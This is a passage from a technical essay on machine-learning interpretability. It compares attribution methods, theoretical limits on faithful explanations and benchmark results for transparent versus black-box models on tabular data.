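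People also tend to infer more from Shapley values than the values support. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model of heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for the doctor's 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older, but this follows only if the model is additive, with no interactions between features. Günther and colleagues show a case where the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients, but the model's prediction for one particular patient falls as they increase that patient's age.

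The rectangle shows that a side's Shapley value can differ from the effect of changing that side. Lengthening x₁ from 2 to 3 while x₂ stays at 3 raises the area from 6 to 9. With a baseline of (0, 0), both Shapley values rise from 3 to 4.5, so half of the increase caused by x₁ is credited to x₂, even though x₂ did not change.

### Following the slope

The methods so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sorts explanation methods by how much access they need. Some also require the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes. Calculating the gradient normally requires the model's weights, so an outsider who can only send inputs to a company's model can't use these methods directly.

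The calculation behind gradient descent can also hold the weights fixed and find how the output changes with each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers. Near a picture I₀, they approximate the score for a class c, such as "dog", by

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes w for all the pixels. Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs, keep the largest of the three, and display the result as a picture called a saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would have a large effect on the score, but the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall.

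They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, which don't show where objects are. So the maps contain information about location. The result is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful to the network, since a network may recognise a dog partly from the grass around it, and a faithful map would highlight that grass.

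For the rectangle, the slope for x₁ is 3, the length of the other side, and the slope for x₂ is 2. These are the same numbers as in the proxy from random nudges. In general, such a proxy approaches the gradient as the nudges become very small.

For the same reason, it can miss effects that need a larger change. In the lender's model ReLU(income − debt), both slopes are zero for the applicant whose debt exceeds their income, even though the debt is why the output is zero.

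Slopes can also change erratically. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, ran an image network on successive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The slopes of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so an explanation based on them would flicker while the network's answer stayed almost the same. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the slopes over many slightly altered copies of the picture.

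Integrated Gradients averages the slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. On the way from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope for x₁ rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, which multiplied by 2 gives a score of 3. The slope for x₂ averages 1, which multiplied by 3 also gives 3. These scores equal the Shapley values, although Integrated Gradients calculates them from slopes.

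### Different questions about the same rectangle

Occlusion is a simpler method that removes one input at a time and records how far the output falls. Setting either side of the rectangle to zero reduces the area from 6 to 0, so both sides get a score of 6.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How fast does the area grow if this side grows slightly? |
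| Occlusion with zero | 6 | 6 | How much area would disappear without this side? |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | What is this side's share of the area, starting from nothing? |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | What is this side's share of the growth from a 1-by-1 square? |

All of these scores describe x₁x₂ correctly. The slopes are right because lengthening x₁ by a small amount adds three times that amount to the area. The Shapley values from (0, 0) are right because the two sides together produce an area of 6 and neither produces any area alone. But they aren't interchangeable. Someone with enough material to lengthen only one side slightly should choose the side of length 2, since its slope is larger. Someone relying on the equal Shapley values would wrongly conclude that the choice makes no difference.

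In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), Deng, Zou and colleagues show that much of the variety among methods comes from how they treat interactions between inputs. They prove that all fourteen methods score an input with a weighted sum of the effects it has alone and jointly with others, but use different weights. Shapley values split a joint effect equally among the inputs involved, while occlusion gives all of it to each of them. Measured from zero, the area of a rectangle is entirely a joint effect, so the occlusion scores add up to 12. Deng and colleagues count this as a fault because they require the shares of a joint effect to add up to that effect. This rule is sensible for dividing credit but matters less to someone who only wants to know what would happen if an input were missing.

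*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) similarly shows that LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, plain gradients and four other methods all fit a linear proxy to the model. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. The paper also proves that no single explanation can be close to a complicated model in every neighbourhood, as the rectangle's linear proxy illustrates at (4, 5). So when two methods disagree about a real network, one may have failed, or both may be correct for the inputs and error measures they use.

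### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a similar input that would have produced a different decision, rather than giving scores. Suppose a planning office accepts only rectangles with an area of at least 8. An applicant whose rectangle has sides of 2 and 3 could get it accepted by lengthening the first side to about 2.67 or the second to 4. The smallest change by straight-line distance is to lengthen both, to about 2.42 and 3.31. A program can search for such inputs just by running the model, but someone has to choose how to measure the size of a change, and that choice determines which suggestion the applicant gets.

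Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would get it with a balance of $14,000. If she takes two years to save the money, she will be 34, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model would accept a 34-year-old with that balance. It doesn't even guarantee that $15,000 would be enough. In an example with German credit data, the advice to save 100 marks stops being valid if the applicant opens a checking account. An applicant who saw only the advice would have no reason to suspect this.

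### Why a proxy can be readable when the network is not

These proxies are readable because they reproduce only part of what the network does. The most obvious way to simplify a proxy is to have it cover a smaller region. The formula 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3) approximates x₁x₂ near (2, 3), and a person can read it like a scorecard because it has no interaction term. It can omit that term, (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), only because the term is tiny near (2, 3). In a real network, fewer units switch on or off within a small region.

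LIME's explanation also uses fewer variables than the model. A text classifier may use thousands of words, and the explanation keeps perhaps ten. This works well if the omitted words have little effect on the output being explained, but not if their many small effects add up to a large one.

Other methods describe only one aspect of the network's behaviour. A gradient map shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, and a counterfactual gives one change to the input that would reverse a decision. Shapley values summarise the network's outputs for every subset of the inputs as one number per input. None of these methods describes the steps inside the network, unlike the substitute models some researchers use to trace its circuits.

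In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the size of the region it describes. Shrinking the region allows a simpler surrogate with the same fidelity, or a more faithful one that is equally complex, but the explanation then applies to fewer cases. In one experiment, they fitted linear surrogates to a small neural network within circles of different sizes around the same point. The first input's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. A reader who didn't know the size of the circle could not tell whether raising that input makes the network's answer more or less likely.

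## Theoretical limits on short and faithful explanations

Rudin argues that no method can produce an explanation of a true black box that is both short and right about every input. If so, better methods could not eliminate the trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity, fidelity and coverage.

### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, so if a complicated model is necessary, every simpler explanation must differ from it somewhere.

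In her view, even a fairly small error rate is a serious problem. An explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%. A reader who can't tell which inputs those are has no good reason to trust the explanation of any particular output. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one when something goes wrong.

Rudin considers the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS a real case of her example, an explanation that wrongly uses race. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If risk falls with age along a curve, a straight line won't fit it exactly, and the linear model's race term can account for some of the error. Rudin would rather call such models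 "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Rudin's argument has a gap, because two models can compute the same function and differ greatly in length. If a network with 20,301 parameters computed exactly x₁x₂, the formula would describe its outputs perfectly and be far shorter. Rudin allows for this by saying that the original model would then count as interpretable. Her conclusion therefore holds only for networks that have no short equivalent, and her argument provides no way to identify them.

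A "wrong" explanation can also be either false or incomplete. For a rectangle with sides x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the slope of the area with respect to x₁ is 3. This is true but leaves out nearly everything about the function. A surrogate tree gives an answer for every input, so it is false wherever it disagrees with the network. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest against global surrogates and weaker against explanations that cover less.

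### The factivity dilemma and Oh's reply

The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz describe a similar problem as a dilemma, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes up. On one traditional view, an explanation must be "factive", meaning that everything in it is true. A completely accurate account of a large network would be as hard to follow as the network itself. A simplified account would be easier to follow but partly false, so it would not meet this standard.

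Oh replies that scientists accept the second option all the time. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), is strictly false. The true period is about 0.2% longer for a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, and about 18% longer for one that swings 90 degrees. The formula is useful because physicists know when it fails and by how much. Oh uses the term "bounded factivity" for the idea that an explanation can be good enough if it is true within stated limits, it makes testable predictions, and its users know where it departs from the truth. Oh adds that a transparent model also simplifies the world, so people who accept it despite its errors should be willing to accept a proxy for a network on the same terms.

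The comparison with physics works for the rectangle, where the linear proxy omits exactly (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3). An engineer who runs LIME on a large network gets no such formula. The engineer can measure the average error by running the network on more altered inputs, but even if the average is low, the error on the next input can be large. Oh concedes that bounded factivity is still a philosophical idea without measurable criteria, and leaves open what bounds would be sufficient.

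Oh also defends post-hoc explanation only for scientific research, and leaves out generative models. In research, a proxy can suggest a hypothesis that scientists then test on the phenomenon itself, as in the study of pancreas tissue that Oh relies on. If the tests support the hypothesis, it hardly matters whether the proxy was faithful to the network. But a rejected borrower wants to know about the bank's model, and experiments on the outside world can't make up for an unfaithful answer.

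### An inequality for complete explanations

Rudin's argument and the dilemma both rest on the assumption that an accurate account of a good model has to be long. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this assumption, showing that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all hold at once. The proof requires a number or a strict definition for each of the four.

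The measure of performance is perplexity, 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct output y for the input x. A model that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3 bits. Lower values are better on both scales.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints them has to contain essentially the whole list. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x.

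An explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness, on the grounds that nobody can understand a text that is too long to read. In binary, their inequality for an explanation e of the model's behaviour on the input x is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

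where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the number of bits per character, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns the explanation into a way of compressing y:

1. If sender and receiver both know the probabilities Q, a standard code can transmit y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. An output with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits, plus a small fixed overhead.
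2. A faithful explanation supplies those probabilities. So a fixed decoder, followed by the explanation and the code for y, makes a program that prints y.
3. No program that prints y can be shorter than the shortest one, which has C(y|x) bits.

The term 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the fixed programs. If a model predicted well and had a very short faithful explanation, the two together would compress y further than is possible.

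Suppose someone asks for a table of facts, and the shortest program for the correct table has 10,000 bits. With c set to zero and 7 bits per character, the inequality gives these minimum lengths:

| Probability of the correct table | Log perplexity | Shortest possible faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 9,973 bits, or 1,425 characters |
| 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 3,000 bits | 6,975 bits, or 997 characters |
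| 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰ | 9,900 bits | 88 bits, or 13 characters |

A better model needs a longer explanation, but even 1,425 characters fit on a page. A program can always print y by containing it in full, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and for a model that answers only yes or no, it requires almost no length at all.

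The limit is more serious when an explanation has to cover many inputs. One can apply the inequality to a million yes-or-no questions by treating them as one long input. Suppose the million correct answers can't be compressed below 500,000 bits, and the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9. Its total log perplexity is about 152,000 bits, so a faithful explanation needs at least 348,000 bits. That is almost 50,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 words. Someone could read that in under an hour, but probably couldn't keep it all in mind while judging a case.

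### What the inequality leaves open

Randomness alone does not make an environment hard to explain. For a million coin flips, C(y|x) is about a million bits, but so is the log perplexity of the best possible model, and the explanation "each side has a probability of one half" is both short and faithful. Suzuki and Wang therefore point out that replacing Kolmogorov complexity with entropy, the usual measure of randomness, gives no limit on the length of the explanation. The inequality matters in complex environments, where outputs are predictable but only to someone who knows a great deal. Object recognition would fit this description if, as Lillicrap and Kording describe it, it involves many facts that don't follow from one another.

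Nobody can check directly whether a real task is complex in this sense, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program for a task shows that its complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that tasks like writing text are complex, which they find plausible because nobody managed to produce good text by machine before large language models.

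By one estimate, a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, has 28 billion bits and would take seven years to read. The full list of weights is therefore too long to be an interpretable explanation, but a much shorter faithful explanation may exist.

The constant c is negative, and its magnitude grows with the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If the reader already knows a lot, that program is long and the inequality is weaker. For example, "it recites the Gettysburg Address" completely explains an output of some 270 words to anyone who knows the speech by heart. The table above sets c to zero, so it makes the limit look stricter than it is for a well-informed reader.

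Suzuki and Wang list two further limitations. Their proof covers only complete faithfulness, so an explanation that gets one probability slightly wrong falls outside it, and the inequality doesn't give the minimum length of an explanation that is 99% right. The proof also doesn't account for running time. A short program that takes a century to produce an answer would count as a short explanation, although nobody could use it. Shortness is also necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be understandable, since even a short program of a thousand characters can be too dense to read.

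Within those limits, the result applies to any form of explanation, including rules, text and computer code. It also covers accounts of a network's inner workings, because one can treat the values of the internal units as part of the output. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume all explanations will be incomplete.

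### The cost of finding a short, true explanation

A short explanation can be perfectly faithful even if it describes only part of a program's behaviour. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets a program reject papers. The editor might tell an author that the paper was rejected because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it. Computer scientists call this a sufficient reason, meaning a set of features whose values determine the output regardless of the values of the other features.

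Short and faithful explanations can be difficult to find. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output: weighted sums with a cut-off, like a scorecard; decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches may rejoin; and ReLU networks. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

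| Question about one input | Weighted sum | Decision diagram | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features settle the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k features that settles it? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

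No known fast method solves every case of any problem with one of the other labels, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Most also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

The stroke scorecard shows why it is easy to find the smallest sufficient reason for a weighted sum's result. Suppose a hospital treats three points or more as high risk, and a patient of 80 with diabetes, high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has five points. To find the smallest sufficient reason, one adds the largest contributions first until they reach three points. The stroke gives two points and diabetes one, so those two features guarantee a high-risk result whatever the other features are. This works because each feature is always worth the same number of points.

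In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Being certain that a set of features determines the output may therefore require trying every combination of values for the remaining features. If 30 features remain and each has two possible values, there are about a billion combinations, which a computer that runs the network a million times a second can check in about 18 minutes. With 60 remaining features, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years.

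Barceló and colleagues show why a fast method for checking sufficient reasons in every network is unlikely. ReLU units can compute logical operations. If x and y are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Such units can be combined into a network that computes any logical formula. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons in every network could therefore also quickly decide whether any given formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

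"Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity" also finds a difference between shallow and deep networks. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, determining how few input changes would alter a network's output is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This supports the common view, repeated by Adadi and Berrada, that depth makes a network harder to explain.

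The table's results don't always match how readable a model seems. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, which most people would call transparent. Counting is formally as hard for weighted sums as for networks, but it is fast when the sum's weights are small whole numbers, like those on scorecards. Barceló and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the choice of questions and don't consider it the definitive notion of interpretability.

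### Questions about one input and about all inputs

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extend these questions to a model's behaviour as a whole. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every input, so it must include every feature that ever makes a difference. Global questions are harder than local ones for weighted sums, but for networks and decision trees, finding the smallest global set is easier than finding the smallest local one.

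Weighted sums are hard because a feature can have a weight and still never change the answer. For example, a model might give 6, 10, 14 and 1 points for four features and answer yes at 13 or more. The last feature would change the answer only if the others added up to exactly 12, and no combination of 6, 10 and 14 does. This is easy to check with four features, but with hundreds of features and large weights, it is hard to determine whether any combination gives the required total.

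Each model has only one minimal global set of input features, while a single output can have an enormous number of minimal local sets, so a global explanation leaves less to search through. But in a network with a vocabulary of thousands of words, nearly every word is likely to matter for some text, so the global set would explain very little because it would be close to a list of the whole vocabulary.

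Examining a network's internals doesn't avoid the problem either. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one of its behaviours. Oh cites a proof by Adolfi and colleagues that finding concise circuits is typically NP-hard or worse.

### What NP-hard means in practice

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, and NP-hardness describes only a problem's worst cases. Airlines, for example, schedule their crews every day, although crew scheduling is NP-hard.

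The complexity results do not rule out strong guarantees of fidelity for most models, although Oh reads them that way. The proofs use networks built to copy logical formulas, and trained networks may be easier to explain. People can also accept a reason that isn't the smallest. Bassan and colleagues describe a simple procedure that starts with all the features and checks them one by one, dropping each if the rest still determine the output. It needs only one check per feature, although each check can be slow for a network.

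Giving up certainty reduces the computation even more. An engineer can fix the features in question, fill in the others at random and run the network 10,000 times. The share of runs with the same output will usually be within one percentage point of the true share. This takes little computation even for a large network. Barceló and colleagues prove that counts for networks are also hard to approximate, but their result concerns approximations whose error is small relative to the count. Such accuracy matters when the settings that change the output are extremely rare, say one in a billion, because random runs would miss them.

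So these results count much more against proxies that come with a guarantee than against proxies that come with an error rate. The difference matters for some purposes, such as checking whether decisions depend on gender. Bassan and colleagues note that a protected feature such as gender should be redundant, meaning that it never appears in any minimal sufficient reason. Anyone reading a scorecard without a line for gender can see that it meets this requirement. For a network that receives gender as an input, an engineer can swap the value for 3,000 randomly chosen applicants. If the swap would change the decision for one applicant in a thousand, this test has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. A regulator might be satisfied if the test found none, but that wouldn't prove that gender is redundant.

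### When attribution scores do no better than guessing

SHAP and Integrated Gradients avoid this search by giving each feature a score, and both have attractive mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these properties make the scores unreliable for some of the questions people most often ask.

Bilodeau and colleagues study feature scores with two properties. The first, which they call completeness, is the adding-up property of Shapley values. The second is linearity, which here means that if a model has no interactions between features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. They ask what can be learned from such scores about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that feature at all.

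Attribution scores that satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to the change in output from a baseline, can fail to show how the output responds to a small change in input. For example, two models might take income as their only input. The first computes 0.8 × income. The second computes 2 × ReLU(income) − 3 × ReLU(income − 3), which rises until an income of 3 and then falls by 1 for each further unit. With a baseline of zero and an income of 5, both models output 4, so completeness requires both scores to be 4, even though a little more income raises the first output and lowers the second. At an income of 9, the second model's output and score are both zero, although the output is still falling.

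The general proof shows that, whatever a model does near the input, one can preserve that behaviour and change the model further away to give the attribution score any value. The proof requires part of the baseline to lie outside the region of interest and the models to be flexible enough to allow such changes, as ReLU networks are.

The theorem covers every rule that uses the score to guess the model's behaviour, such as whether its output rises or falls. The rule's lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1, the same total a coin toss would give.

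This guarantee is about the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by studying a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a chosen at random. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range to find the true answers, and compared these with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but failed in many cases. On the images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was rather harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually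 look at whole regions of a saliency map.

People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. Those rules may have had no effect, but their Shapley values alone couldn't establish that.

### Why a direct test escapes

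The theorem does not cover methods without these two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are fully reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even on those questions. For larger changes, gradients can also fail.

A more dependable approach is to ask the model directly. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark in the corner. An engineer can change the watermark at random many times and see whether the output moves. For a single feature, n runs detect a real response with a probability of

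1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. Here ε is the smallest response that counts, δ is the size of the change to the feature, and L limits how fast the output can change. With a response of 1%, a change of 5% and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues arrive at roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. The engineer also has to know L, and for a large network that can be hard to establish.

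Direct tests succeed because they run the model on the inputs that the question is about. A SHAP value combines the model's outputs on those inputs with its outputs on others that may be far away, and nobody can separate them afterwards. But somebody has to think of the question before running a direct test. SHAP scores every feature, including ones nobody suspected, so it can still help people choose what to test.

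A faithful explanation may also change when a network is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and spending rise and fall together. One network may rely on income, while another that is just as accurate relies on spending. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one network and spending first for the other, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. This matters to scientists who want to learn which factor is important in the world, and to companies that retrain their models every month. Someone who only needs to explain one finished network can give up stability and keep a faithful ranking.

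### Which results favour proxies

Suzuki and Wang's inequality is the best theoretical support for using proxies. If a model performs a complex task well, no explanation of it can be both complete and short, so rejecting a proxy for being incomplete would mean rejecting every readable explanation of that model. But the inequality supports incomplete explanations in general and doesn't favour LIME or SHAP over a sentence about a single tested behaviour. It is also compatible with Rudin's alternative, which is to use a simple model instead of the complex one and accept any loss of performance.

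The complexity results favour that alternative wherever people need certainty, because some questions that are easy to answer for a scorecard can be practically impossible to answer for a network. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues counts against one common proxy, the all-purpose list of scores, at least for predicting the effect of a change. Step 4 of the argument therefore holds only in a narrower form: a proxy can give adequate reasons if somebody has specified the question and measured how often the answers are wrong.

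## Benchmark comparisons of complex and transparent models

The case for proxies depends on step 2, the claim that a simpler model would do worse, because nobody needs a proxy if a transparent model predicts as well as a black box. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and says that in years of work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and credit she has not found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

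### Rudin's case for simple models

Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns mean something on their own, like age or number of earlier arrests. She writes that once an analyst has prepared the variables in such data, logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and short lists of rules often predict about as well as deep networks. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains for images.

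Part of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team read a model, noticed a mistake in the data or a false assumption, and prepared the data again. The team's most accurate models used only a few meaningful variables. Rudin concludes that a benchmark on a fixed dataset leaves out one of the main ways readable models gain accuracy. She also considers it unfair to compare a tree-learning algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, as a chart like DARPA's might.

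Her best-known example is about predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
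4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, COMPAS has similar rates of true and false positives, although it uses more than 130 factors. More factors also create more chances for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

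(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. Finding the best list of rules is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

The COMPAS comparison is a weaker test of step 2 than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box mainly because it is secret. The example is therefore good evidence that courts gain nothing from the secrecy, but it doesn't compare a simple model with a complicated one. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted new arrests about equally well.

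In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on these data, and a transparent model that she had helped to build won one of the prizes.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, is the set of models that predict about as well as the best one. In symbols,

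R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where F is the family of models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the most accurate model, and ε is the extra error that one is willing to tolerate.

The set of models with about the same accuracy can be very large, because data are limited and outcomes are partly random. In a test on 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so models can be impossible to rank by accuracy even when they disagree about many individuals. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, since very different methods often score about the same on the same data.

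If the set is large and its members differ a lot in their predictions, some of them are probably close to a simple function, and then that simple function is probably in the set too. For example, suppose the best weight for diabetes in a scorecard is 1.3 points, but any weight from 0.7 to 1.8 predicts nearly as well. A range wider than 1 always contains a whole number, so the scorecard can give diabetes one point with little loss of accuracy. If only weights between 1.28 and 1.32 worked, a whole-number scorecard would have to be less accurate.

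This argument is only probabilistic, because having many models doesn't guarantee that any of them is simple. For example, swapping a network's hidden units gives many networks that all compute the same complicated function. The argument also suggests that simple models should fail when the inputs almost completely determine the outcome and there are plenty of examples, because few functions will then come close to the best one. Recognising objects in photographs is probably such a case, while predicting an arrest two years ahead is not.

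### Additive models

Many recent comparisons use generalized additive models, or GAMs, which are more flexible than scorecards. A GAM computes

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each f is a curve learned from the data. A scorecard might give one point for being 75 or older, while a GAM can let the risk rise slowly until 60 and steeply afterwards. A reader can plot each curve and see what that variable contributes, whatever the values of the others.

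A plain GAM, however, cannot represent interactions between variables. For the rectangle with sides between 0 and 5, the best additive approximation of the area is 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 6.25. It accounts for 86% of the variation, compared with 72% for the tree with four leaves. It gives 6.25 for the rectangle whose area is 6, but −6.25 when both sides are 0. Some GAMs add terms for selected pairs of variables, and a term for x₁ and x₂ together would remove the error in this example. As an example of Rudin's point about preparing variables well, an analyst could also predict the logarithm of the area, which is exactly log x₁ + log x₂.

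Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned all fourteen and trained 68,500 models in total. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data, which still allows that a GAM can match the black boxes on many datasets and lose on others. They finished the experiments by September 2024, before most of the opaque models that now lead the rankings for tabular data existed.

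*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The paper advises starting with a linear model or a tree, then trying a generalized additive model (GAM), and measuring how much each step improves performance.

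*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared transparent methods with one another on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two classes. It lists sixteen methods but counts four of them twice, once for each kind of task, so twelve are distinct.

The explainable boosting machine, a GAM that can include pairs of variables, ranked first at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with another GAM and a regression that uses powers and products of the variables. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. In classification, the boosting machine led only slightly, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

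When the task is to predict a number, more flexible models are more accurate, even among transparent models, but some of that flexibility makes them harder to read. Billa and colleagues note that the regression with powers and products predicts better than a plain linear one but produces much longer formulas. They also found that the algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard one, and its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate.

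### Comparisons with the strongest opaque models

The accuracy lost by using a transparent model varies widely between datasets. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested several models on seven public datasets in *XNNTAB*. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

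| Task | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
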